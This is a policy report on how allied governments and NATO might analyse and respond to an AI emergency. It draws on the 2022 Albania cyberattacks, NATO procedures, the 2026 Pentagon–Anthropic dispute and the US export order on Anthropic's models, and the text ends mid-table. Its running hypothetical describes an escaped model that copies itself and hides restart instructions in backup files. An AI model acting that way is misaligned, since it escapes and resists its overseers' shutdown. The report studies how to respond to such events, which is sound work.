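Five teams that usually err together are only slightly more accurate than one, and doubling their number barely helps. Adding teams never reduces the variance of their average estimate below r times that of a single team, where r is the correlation between their errors. Two fairly independent teams do better than ten that rely on the same source.

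The American and British governments regularly coordinated their assessments of Iraq's weapons and at times made them more alike by playing down or removing points on which they disagreed, according to records obtained by the National Security Archive. British officials put nuclear allegations into their own paper because Bush and his vice-president had made them publicly, although British intelligence officials were sceptical. Anyone comparing the two governments' papers would have seen agreement on points that officials had disputed.

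Wider membership helps only if the new teams are competent and see the evidence. Suppose five more teams join the first five, and their typical errors are twice as large because they have less skill or have seen only a summary. Even if the newcomers' errors have a correlation of just 0.3 with each other's and with those of the first five, the variance of the simple average rises from 84% to 95% of one good team's variance. Giving the weaker teams less weight would avoid this, but somebody would have to know which teams were weaker.

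The formula also treats every team as one more opinion to average. The IAEA did something more useful when it showed that the Niger documents were false. Comparing separate tests can also expose errors, as it did when three AI institutes found the error in Singapore's maths score. To get this benefit in an emergency, teams would need to record their first judgements before reading each other's, and to state which findings come from the same log or informant. In the example of the escaped model, Japan's institute could add a great deal by examining the traffic in Japanese data centres itself, but its agreement would add very little if it had received only an American summary.

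## NATO: the cyberattacks on Albania and access to frontier models

NATO would bring many more governments into an emergency analysis than Five Eyes, but most of them could do little of the technical work themselves. In 2022 one of its smaller members, Albania, suffered a destructive cyberattack and needed outside help to work out what had happened. Microsoft and American government teams did most of the analysis that later became public. NATO itself gave political support and some expert help, but it never described the expert help in detail.

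### Two attacks in one summer

The attackers got in about 14 months before they did any visible damage. FBI and CISA's *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022) traces the break-in to an old flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents. For about a year the attackers periodically copied emails. In May and June 2022 they moved through the government's networks collecting passwords. On 15 July they released ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files. When Albanian staff began to respond, the attackers used a second program that wiped disks.

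About 95% of Albania's government services were online, according to *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*, a case study from the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia. The state's IT agency had to close access to them for a time, and the government did not announce that its main portal was fully working again until 12 August. The attackers called themselves HomeLand Justice and complained that Albania was sheltering about 3,000 people linked to an Iranian opposition group. Iran denied involvement.

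On 7 September Albania publicly blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations, which no country had done over a cyberattack before. Two days later attackers hit the police system that records who enters and leaves the country. Officials suspended it, and queues formed at the border.

| Date in 2022 | Days after the first attack | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | 20 | Mandiant, an American security company, publishes an analysis that points to Iran |
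| 7 September | 54 | Albania and the United States blame Iran |
| 8 September | 55 | Microsoft publishes its findings; NATO's council condemns the attack |
| 21 September | 68 | NATO officials visit Albania; the FBI and CISA publish their technical advisory |

### Who worked out what had happened

The Albanian government asked Microsoft to lead the investigation shortly after the July attack. Microsoft (2022) concluded with high confidence that groups sponsored by Iran were responsible, and with moderate confidence that those who first broke in had links to a group associated with Iran's intelligence ministry. Microsoft found that the wiping program used the same licence key as one that Iranian state hackers had used against an energy company in 2019. The ransomware carried a digital certificate that Microsoft had seen on only 15 other files, several of which had links to Iran. Microsoft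 thought it unlikely that another country was posing as Iran, because the messages closely mirrored those in earlier attacks on Iranian targets.

Microsoft had written the software through which the attackers entered, so it had the right experts and a great deal of data, but it also had an interest in how people explained the break-in. Its report attributes the entry to an unpatched server and a misconfigured account. That may well be right, and Albanian prosecutors later investigated several IT staff. But an AI developer that led the inquiry into its own escaped model would be in the same position, and allied governments would want someone else to check the result.

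American officials could do some of that checking. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Iran's Cyberattack Against Albania* (2022) reports that government teams had been in the country "for weeks" alongside private companies. Because the teams and companies worked together, their agreement that Iran was responsible is weaker evidence than two separate findings would be, though the American government presumably had intelligence of its own. The FBI and CISA then published digital fingerprints of the attackers' files, with a marking that let anyone pass them on. A network administrator in Kenya could search for them without asking Washington. Cloud firms would need this kind of warning about an escaped model. But the fingerprints came out 12 days after the second attack, which used similar techniques and malware. Albania's own defenders had presumably seen the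 details earlier.

NATO's contribution is harder to assess. Every member has a seat in its main decision-making body, the North Atlantic Council (2022). The council condemned the attack and wrote that allies "acknowledge" the statements by Albania and others blaming Iran. It did not itself blame Iran there, although the CCDCOE summary says NATO did. On 13 September a reporter told NPR Illinois (2022) that American teams were working in Albania and in Montenegro, which had suffered a ransomware attack, but that NATO had not yet sent a team to either. Eight days later, when its officials met Albania's defence minister in Tirana, NATO (2022) announced that "NATO and Allied cyber experts" were supporting their Albanian colleagues. It did not say how many experts there were or what they were doing. In a study of NATO and cyber defence, Codreanu judged both the immediate aid and the public statements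 rather vague.

A defender of NATO could argue that the alliance worked as intended, since it has never needed a large laboratory of its own if its members contribute theirs. The White House statement calls Albania "our NATO Ally". After the September attack, the US military sent two dozen people to search Albanian networks for intruders, and they returned before the end of the year, according to The Record's *Iran-linked incidents spurred Cyber Command to send 'hunt forward' team to Albania*. U.S. Cyber Command's *Committed Partners in Cyberspace* (2023) adds that the Americans also gained "unique insights into malicious cyber activity".

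But help of this kind depends on one member's spare capacity and attention. Two small countries needed American specialists in the same month, and in an AI emergency twenty countries might need them at once. In July 2023 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, complained that the US Congress was not giving enough money for his country's cyber defence. The Record's *Albania's PM complains US is not providing country with cyberdefense funds* (2023) reports his remark that people sometimes stop treating a problem as a problem once it leaves the news.

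Albania also considered invoking Article 5, the collective defence clause of NATO's founding treaty, but decided not to. NATO has accepted since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger the clause. Article 5 lets each member choose what action it thinks necessary, so invoking it would not have obliged anyone to use force or send forensic analysts. Albania was already getting help from the United States and from companies without it. Article 5 is even less suited to an escaped AI model, because there may be no attacker.

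### How fast the council can meet

Article 4 is better suited to an AI emergency. It lets any member call for consultation when it believes its territory, independence or security is under threat, and requires no proof of an attack or of who was responsible. If the Netherlands discovered an escaped model in its data centres, it could raise the matter with all the allies that day.

The council can meet quickly because every member keeps an ambassador at NATO's headquarters in Brussels. It met on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 10 September 2025 it discussed Russian drones that had entered Polish airspace the night before. It sometimes takes longer, as when Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace on Friday 19 September 2025 and the council met to discuss it the following Tuesday.

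Allies can take far longer to find out what happened than to meet. On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, they resolved that Article 5 would apply if the attack had come from abroad. The Belfer Center's *NATO's Article 5 Explained* recounts that they did not confirm this until 2 October, after a briefing on the investigation. They had waited almost three weeks for evidence, which the United States supplied.

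One encouraging counterexample is the missile that killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów on 15 November 2022. Many people at first suspected Russia. NATO's ambassadors met the next morning, and the secretary general then announced a preliminary finding that a Ukrainian air defence missile had probably gone astray. The allies could reach this conclusion overnight because their radars and aircraft were already monitoring the area. They have no comparable way to monitor what happens inside an AI developer's computers, so in an AI emergency the ambassadors might meet within hours and have almost no evidence to discuss.

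Decisions take even longer when members disagree. NATO members negotiate until nobody objects, rather than voting. For written texts they often use a "silence procedure", in which a draft takes effect unless someone objects before a deadline. The deadline can be a few hours, so consensus can be quick. In February 2003, however, Belgium, France and Germany blocked planning for Türkiye's defence in case of war with Iraq. Türkiye asked for consultation under Article 4 on 10 February, and the allies reached a decision on 16 February only by moving the question to a committee in which France did not sit.

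Because NATO decides by consensus, the United States can block any NATO statement on how dangerous a Californian company's model is. It might do so for good reasons, such as protecting an investigation, or to spare an important company. NATO has faced disputes before in which a member caused the alarm. The Belfer Center includes the Trump administration's threat in January 2026 to seize Greenland, a Danish territory, among the times members have threatened to trigger Article 5.

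### Secrets among 32 governments

NATO's rules for secrets are older and broader than anything the institute network has. Members promise in a 1997 agreement to protect each other's classified information, and a security policy whose modern form dates from 2002 sets out the details. NATO has four classification levels, from Restricted to Cosmic Top Secret. Readers of anything above Restricted must have a clearance as well as a need to know.

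NATO's 32 members have clearance reciprocity. Each government vets its own people and certifies their clearance, and NATO bodies and the other members accept the certificate. A Dutch AI specialist who already holds a certificate could attend a secret briefing in Brussels tomorrow without American vetting. A specialist without one would have to wait for the Dutch authorities to vet them, because NATO does no vetting itself and cannot speed up a member's.

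The certificate gives access only to what members have chosen to release to NATO. Originator control applies here as it does in Five Eyes, and a NOFORN report never enters the system. In the imagined case where the NSA finds that the escaped model hides restart instructions in backup files, the Dutch need the finding because the model is running in their country. Releasing it to NATO would also let thirty other allied governments see it. The Dutch could act just as fast if the NSA sent it to The Hague alone, and fewer people would know. American officials would therefore have little reason to use NATO unless many members needed the same warning.

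A simple calculation shows why they might hesitate. Suppose each government has a 1% chance per year of leaking a particular secret, and that leaks are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of n governments leaks it within the year is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which comes to about 5% for five governments and 28% for 32. The 1% is invented, and real governments differ widely in how well they keep secrets, so the total for NATO may depend on its two or three weakest members. The risk has precedents. Herman Simm, who passed NATO secrets to Russia until his arrest in 2008, had headed the very office in Estonia's defence ministry that was responsible for protecting them.

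The same calculation gives a much lower risk for secrets that matter only briefly. The chance of a leak from any of 32 such governments within one week is about 0.6%. A warning about which machines to isolate loses most of its sensitivity once the machines are off, so an ally could reasonably give it to NATO within hours. The ally could also reasonably withhold a method for making a model design a pathogen, because the method stays dangerous for years.

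Members do sometimes share important secrets with the whole council. In November 2021 the US director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, briefed the allies on Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine. The warning was right, but France and Germany remained doubtful, partly because they remembered the intelligence on Iraq. The Americans had shared their conclusions more freely than their evidence, so other governments had to decide how far to trust them. If a small ally were told that a model was about to attack its power grid, it would have to make the same decision in much less time.

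Under a 1964 agreement, the United States gives NATO members some nuclear information for purposes such as defence planning and training, but not weapon designs. This information has its own marking, ATOMAL, and extra controls. NATO could create a similar category for AI information, covering how to recognise and contain a dangerous model but not how to build one. Negotiating it would take far longer than an emergency allows, so members would have to start beforehand.

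NATO can also share secrets with outsiders. It has had security-of-information agreements with the EU since 2003 and with Japan since 2010, so it could in principle pass them a finding if its originator agreed. But Cyprus, an EU member, has no such agreement with NATO, and its dispute with Türkiye has long kept classified exchange between NATO and the EU narrow. NATO might therefore find it hard to consult in secret with the European Commission, which receives developers' incident reports.

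### The people NATO could call on

NATO has several technical bodies that are easy to confuse. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) runs the alliance's own networks, and its cyber security centre in Belgium defends them around the clock. NATO also keeps rapid reaction teams on standby to help members that ask. These teams would be the obvious ones to send to a hospital or ministry under attack, but they specialise in networks, not the behaviour of AI models.

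After the attacks on Albania, NATO expanded this help. At their Vilnius summit in July 2023, the allies launched a "virtual" support scheme through which members offer each other expert help during a serious cyber incident. A year later in Washington, they agreed to set up an integrated cyber defence centre that would bring civilian and military staff together with industry experts. These changes address the weakness that the attacks exposed, and they would help with an AI emergency that appears as a cyberattack, as most of the early signs in the example would.

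NATO accredits the CCDCOE in Tallinn, but its member countries fund and direct it. It concentrates on research, law, training and exercises, so nobody should expect it to run an emergency response. Its membership is still unusually useful because it includes Japan and South Korea, which are in neither NATO nor Five Eyes. People from those countries already train there with NATO specialists.

The alliance also has a Science and Technology Organization, which took its present form in 2012 and draws on more than 5,000 scientists, most of them employed by member governments, universities and companies. Its research groups typically work for up to three years. Like the Five Eyes defence science programme, it would be useful for finding people who know each other but poorly suited to providing an answer within days.

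### What the AI strategy promised

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in 2021, with principles for the responsible military use of AI, and revised it in July 2024. The revision called for an alliance-wide system for testing and evaluating AI, which would use test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's programme for supporting technology start-ups. It also called for better protection against adversaries' use of AI.

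A working network of test centres would give NATO the laboratories, trained testers and common methods that emergency analysts need. But the strategy mainly addressed whether armed forces could safely adopt a given system. Testing whether a drone's software recognises a tank has little in common with testing whether a general-purpose model can copy itself or guide an attack on a water plant. DIANA's centres mainly let young companies try out their products. They cannot replace teams like those at UK AISI and CAISI, which study frontier models for dangerous abilities.

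The political agreement behind the strategy has also weakened. The International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), an Estonian think tank, argues that allies on both sides of the Atlantic had begun to agree on common principles under American leadership. European governments assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would meet those principles. ICDS (2026) writes that under the second Trump administration, competition with China led Washington to set aside many of the concerns behind the strategy. The Pentagon now puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, while European governments care more about whether AI is safe, transparent and accountable. Allies who disagree about how much testing a model needs before soldiers use it may also disagree about when a model is dangerous enough to shut down.

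### The Ankara summit

By the time NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, the more pressing disagreement was about access to frontier models. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*, which draws on reporting by Politico, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours during a government test. The NSA and CISA were trying out the model, but only a few other countries, including the UK, could evaluate it at first.

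In June Anthropic widened its programme for defenders to around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. European governments soon lost the benefit, because an American export order cut foreign users off from the company's most capable cyber models until 30 June, a week before the summit. The White House had also limited OpenAI's newest model to a small group of approved American firms.

These restrictions matter in an emergency because an analyst who has used a model for months will notice odd behavior that someone seeing it for the first time that night would probably miss. In early July 2026 the British were much better placed than most of NATO to help the Americans, and a majority of the 32 governments could have offered only general expertise.

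Leaders did not make access to frontier models a formal topic. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former head of NATO cyber policy, predicted that allies would discuss it on the sidelines because they avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus. The US State Department's cyber bureau sent nobody. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access to models. An American spokesperson wanted every ally to adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities", a phrase that does not specify who decides which capabilities to trust.

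An official had told Politico beforehand that the closing declaration would mention AI and cyber only briefly. ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026) reports that in the published text the leaders affirmed an "ironclad commitment" to Article 5 and mentioned Iran briefly, without hinting at the quarrel over the American war there. The review covers spending, air defence and Ukraine at some length but does not discuss AI. European leaders mainly wanted to avoid a public argument with Trump, and they succeeded. This was sensible diplomacy, but it left the allies without a public promise that they would keep access to American models in a crisis.

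### OpenAI's models at NATO

Four months later NATO had more access than the summit suggested. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it was working with NCIA to give NATO's core institutions "advanced cybersecurity models" for protecting allied networks. Tucker (2026) made a stronger claim in the headline *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*. The access comes through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for authorised defenders. CyberScoop reported in August that Daybreak offers governments and companies models that OpenAI has not released to the public, including one with weaker safeguards against cyber tasks so that it will help analyse malware or look for flaws.

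According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, as many as 60,000 of the longest hacking runs in the institute network's joint exercise would use. The figure is a poor measure of useful work because it counts what the models read as well as what they write, and agents often read the same files many times. But it does suggest that NATO is past a small trial. NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, said that the agency would learn more about usage patterns and costs as it used the models more, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026).

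Two weeks before the announcement, the CCDCOE ran its annual Crossed Swords exercise in Tallinn, from 2 to 6 November. The exercise trains people in offensive cyber operations alongside conventional military ones. Kovacs reported that AI agents were new to it this year in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026), participants used Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate agents, then worked alongside them, with an emphasis on human oversight.

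Tucker calls these people "NATO operators", which is a little too narrow. Teige (2026), in *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill*, counts more than 250 participants from over 40 countries, so at least nine of the countries were outside the alliance. This is good for emergency analysis, because dozens of governments now have somebody who has built an agent and watched it work, and who may recognise another agent's traces in a network. But the participants practised using AI in cyber operations, which is a different skill from working out why a model had escaped or what it would do next.

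Some European agencies have gone further and used models to look for flaws in real software. EconoTimes reports that Poland's cyber response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of a widely used brand of network equipment. Its researchers directed the work, checked the findings on real devices and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes blocked the attacks they had seen. The EU's cyber agency, ENISA, and a sister body checked 27 software projects with models from several developers. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of them. These teams treated a model's output as a lead and had people verify it, and this is a sound habit for emergency analysts too. OpenAI also supplies national agencies in France and Germany, so several European governments could now compare results without going through NATO.

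NATO is therefore a customer of OpenAI. Its staff can question a model and study the answers, but they have no evident right to see the model's weights, its training records or the logs of what it did for other users. If the escaped model were closely related to one that NATO already uses, its staff could try to reproduce the dangerous behaviour, which would give them an advantage over governments with no access. They would still need the developer to tell them what the escaped copy had done. They would also have to decide whether they could keep using a related model to defend their own networks during the emergency.

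An arrangement like this may also fail just when NATO needs it, because developers can set conditions on military use and the US government can restrict exports. OpenAI has commercial reasons to keep NATO as a customer, but as an American company it would have to obey a US government order.

### The case for AI that Europe can use alone

On 24 November, a week after OpenAI's announcement, ICDS argued that European allies must be able to use AI, especially advanced models, in defence without the United States. Its reasons are mainly military. Armed forces increasingly rely on AI to coordinate weapons, electronic attacks and other operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. American companies dominate the industry, and European countries have adopted military AI unevenly. ICDS wants these countries to coordinate, deploy military AI faster and safely, and build a complete European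 AI industry. Helsing, a defence company, and Mistral, a developer of general-purpose AI models, have already formed an alliance on defence AI, according to The Next Web.

The proposal is part of a larger argument ICDS had made in its review of the Ankara summit. It urged NATO to let European members act through the alliance, without an American veto, when the United States cannot or will not take part. All 32 members would still be able to act together. Applied to AI, this would let a group of European governments issue a joint warning through NATO about an American model even if Washington objected. NATO currently has no procedure for this.

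For emergency analysis, the argument is strong on tools but weak on evidence. Analysts use AI to read logs and search code, and neither the US government nor an American company can switch off a model whose weights a European government holds on its own computers. A European model might also make different mistakes from an American one, so using both could make the analysts' judgements more independent. But a less capable model may miss what a better one would catch, and building a competitive industry will take years and a lot of money.

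A European model also would not let the Dutch inspect the Californian developer's systems. They could study the copy in their own data centres thoroughly and might learn a good deal, but they would still have to ask the Americans how it had escaped and whether there were other copies.

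## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI has been willing to supply NATO, but relations between a developer and a military customer can also break down. In 2026 the US Defense Department fell out with Anthropic over how it could use the company's Claude models, named Anthropic a risk to national security, and began removing Claude from its systems. A developer would hold much of the evidence in an AI emergency, so the dispute suggests some of the risks of making the military the developer's main contact in government.

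### From a contract to the courts

Anthropic had been an eager defence supplier. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive wrote that the company was the first frontier AI company to put models on the government's classified networks and in the national laboratories. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other companies signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

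In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions for Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, for which it thought current models were too unreliable. According to *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026), emails that a court later released show that the dispute was about these limits, not access to the models. Some defence officials concluded more broadly that they could not trust Anthropic to support the military when needed. The company denies this.

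The dates in the table come mainly from the Congressional Research Service and from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei until 27 February to accept all lawful uses |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces that the company is a "supply chain risk" |
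| 6 March | The Pentagon orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic files lawsuits in California and Washington |
| 26 March | The California judge temporarily blocks Trump's order and one of the Pentagon's two designations |
| 8 April | The Washington appeals court refuses to pause the other designation |
| 27 August | The California judge permanently strikes down the designation blocked in March |
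| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

The courts could disagree because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws. The California judge considered a defence procurement law and Hegseth's announcement that no military supplier could do any business with Anthropic. She found that the Pentagon had violated the company's constitutional rights. The Washington court considered a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains, and held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk in its own systems. Together, the rulings allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems and defence contracts, but not to make its suppliers boycott Anthropic.

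Both rulings may be reconsidered. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal the August decision. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full D.C. Circuit would probably rehear the other case, since it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the petition for rehearing appears to be still pending, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in force.

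Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been losing experience with Anthropic's models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that it had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would soon follow. If the escaped model in the running example were Anthropic's, many of the cleared military analysts called in to study it would not have worked with a Claude model for months.

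### Who could still test the models

On 7 April, with both lawsuits under way, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the company gave it to only about 50 partners. American officials badly needed to understand it, and several agencies managed to stay in touch with Anthropic.

While the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security, its own signals intelligence agency, the NSA, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). One of the sources said that others in the department were using it too. Axios could not establish what the NSA did with the model, though most organisations that had it were searching their own networks for flaws.

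CISA, which helps to protect American hospitals, banks and power plants, did not have the model on 21 April, although Anthropic had briefed the agency, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It apparently got access later, because The Next Web's report on NATO's July summit described both agencies as trying the model.

The evidence that CAISI had access to Anthropic's models is stronger for May than for April. On 14 April Politico reported that CAISI was testing Mythos's hacking ability, but Reuters could not immediately confirm this (*Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*, 2026). In early May Claims Journal (2026) warned that the Pentagon dispute might complicate any testing agreement between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government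 test AI models*, CAISI said at about the same time that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated the agreements they had held since 2024. All five leading American developers were then giving CAISI early access to their models.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended one.

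Britain's signals intelligence officials said they had access to the model through UK AISI, a civilian institute. The institute also published its main results on its website, where organisations such as hospitals could read them.

### What kept the testing going

These contacts are a reason to keep safety testing separate from defence contracts. CAISI and UK AISI were not asking Anthropic to let them use Claude in weapons, so they had no reason to join the dispute. A developer that has just lost a military contract can still give a civilian tester access to a model without conceding the disputed terms.

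But separate offices were not enough to protect the testing. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop all use of Anthropic's technology. On its face, the order covered CAISI and the nuclear laboratories as well as the armed forces. The California judge blocked it on 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the announcement had come in early March, CAISI's lawyers would have had to decide whether a safety test counted as "use". Allied governments would be safer if the United States had a rule that procurement disputes cannot suspend testing or emergency analysis.

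Even a short break in access can do a lot of damage. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that AI models' cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At that rate, cyber capabilities would grow about 2.4-fold in the 180 days the Pentagon set for removing Claude, so an evaluator who lost access for that long would return to much more capable models.

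It is hard to say how far the separation itself explains what happened. Mythos was an exceptional model, and even officials who disliked Anthropic wanted it. White House staff were discussing its use in government by mid-April, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). A developer with a weaker model might have lost all its government contacts. The NSA also kept its access despite being part of the Pentagon, so the agencies that stayed in touch were not all civilian. And because there was no emergency, the dispute doesn't show whether Anthropic's engineers would have handed over logs overnight while their company was suing the government.

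### What a military frame may cost

Critics of putting defence bodies in charge of emergency analysis worry that companies and researchers will hold back. In its October petition, Anthropic argued that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Trade groups warned of a "chilling effect" on innovation, and former defence officials and academics reportedly told Congress that no serious investor could build on such a market. These are predictions, some from interested parties, and companies' conduct has not borne them out very well. By 1 May, xAI, Google and six other technology firms had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May.

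The dispute may make other AI developers less willing to tell the Pentagon about their models' limits. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its models were not reliable enough for a particular use, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company. Analysts need to hear about such limits in an emergency. Individual researchers can also refuse military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse.

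Critics also fear that findings will stay secret from the people who must patch systems or write rules. There is some direct evidence for this. An executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) refers to reports from the same period that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who gave the instruction. Some of their colleagues thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

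The secrecy was partial. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes later assessments of two Chinese models and joint work with UK AISI. But rivals' models with public weights are the easiest to write about, so the list is of little use to a hospital that wants to know about an unreleased American model. The June order also creates a clearinghouse for sharing information about software flaws, as Hickok (2026) acknowledges in the otherwise critical *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. That would help the hospital patch its systems, even if it never learned which model had found the flaw.

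Defence bodies may be poorly suited to handling AI accidents and loss of control, because these involve no enemy. The classified process in the June order measures cyber capability, which matters most when someone intends an attack. It would not by itself establish whether a model might copy itself without being asked. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, dismissed a widely shared warning about AI from an Anthropic researcher, but one official's reaction is weak evidence about a whole department. A stronger sign is that a civilian centre, CAISI (by then renamed CAISSI), issued guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing.

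Finally, governments outside the alliance may distrust a warning from a military body. Suppose copies of the escaped model turn up on servers in Shanghai, and the Pentagon asks Beijing to shut them down. Chinese officials would have to consider whether the Americans were trying to disable something useful or learn how China's networks respond. Nobody has tested how they would react. The closest evidence comes from friendlier countries, some of which reportedly renewed their efforts to rely less on American technology after the June export order against Anthropic's models. Beijing might not trust a warning from CAISI much more, even though CAISI is civilian, because it assesses Chinese models and has promised to promote American values. Singapore's institute, or the institute network as a whole, would probably be more credible.

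### What defence bodies would bring

Defence bodies have far more money than the civilian network. One of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts had a ceiling about 18 times the $11 million in research funding announced at the network's launch. Defence bodies also have staff on duty at night, secure communications, and commanders who can send a team abroad without first having to find the money. Civilian agencies can be more fragile. By April 2026 CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. Its acting director told Congress that its resources were more limited than he would like.

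Most developers are also willing to work with the military. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon and now supplies NATO, although the Pentagon deal reportedly led some users to uninstall ChatGPT. Anthropic objected to only two uses. The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that a supplier should not decide in the middle of a war which lawful orders its product will support. The Washington court gave this argument great weight in April. According to MeriTalk, the judges balanced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's need for AI during an active conflict.

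That argument is about who controls a weapon, though, and an analyst investigating why a model escaped does not need the right to use it in a weapon. Governments can also use defence bodies' expertise without having them manage the relationship with the developer. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for tests in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The developers deal with a civilian office, and cleared staff can still compare a model's answers with weapons secrets.

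## The US export order of June 2026 and earlier halts in intelligence sharing

Membership of Five Eyes or NATO did not guarantee governments access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of them, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department withdrew its order 18 days later. Allies have stopped sharing intelligence before, but usually on a single subject or with a single country. Those halts are an imperfect guide to AI, because the laws and officials that control intelligence reports differ from those that control models.

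### Who had the Mythos models before the order

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. The group grew from about 50 partners in April to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, according to The Next Web's article *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

Britain did best among the allies. Besides testing Mythos Preview in April, UK AISI helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's next public model, Fable 5, in the weeks before its release. The British testers, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

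The EU waited much longer for access. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the US order ended the offer days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU's cyber agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, five months after UK AISI first tested a Mythos model. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

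Unlike UK AISI, the European Commission's AI Office has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models and require access to them. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. UK AISI already had a relationship with Anthropic and a team that could find things the company wanted to know. These probably mattered more in April than any alliance did, since most EU countries are also in NATO.

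### The order, day by day

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong protections against misuse, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. The dates in the table come mainly from Anthropic's June statement, its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

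| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warns senior US officials about Fable 5 |
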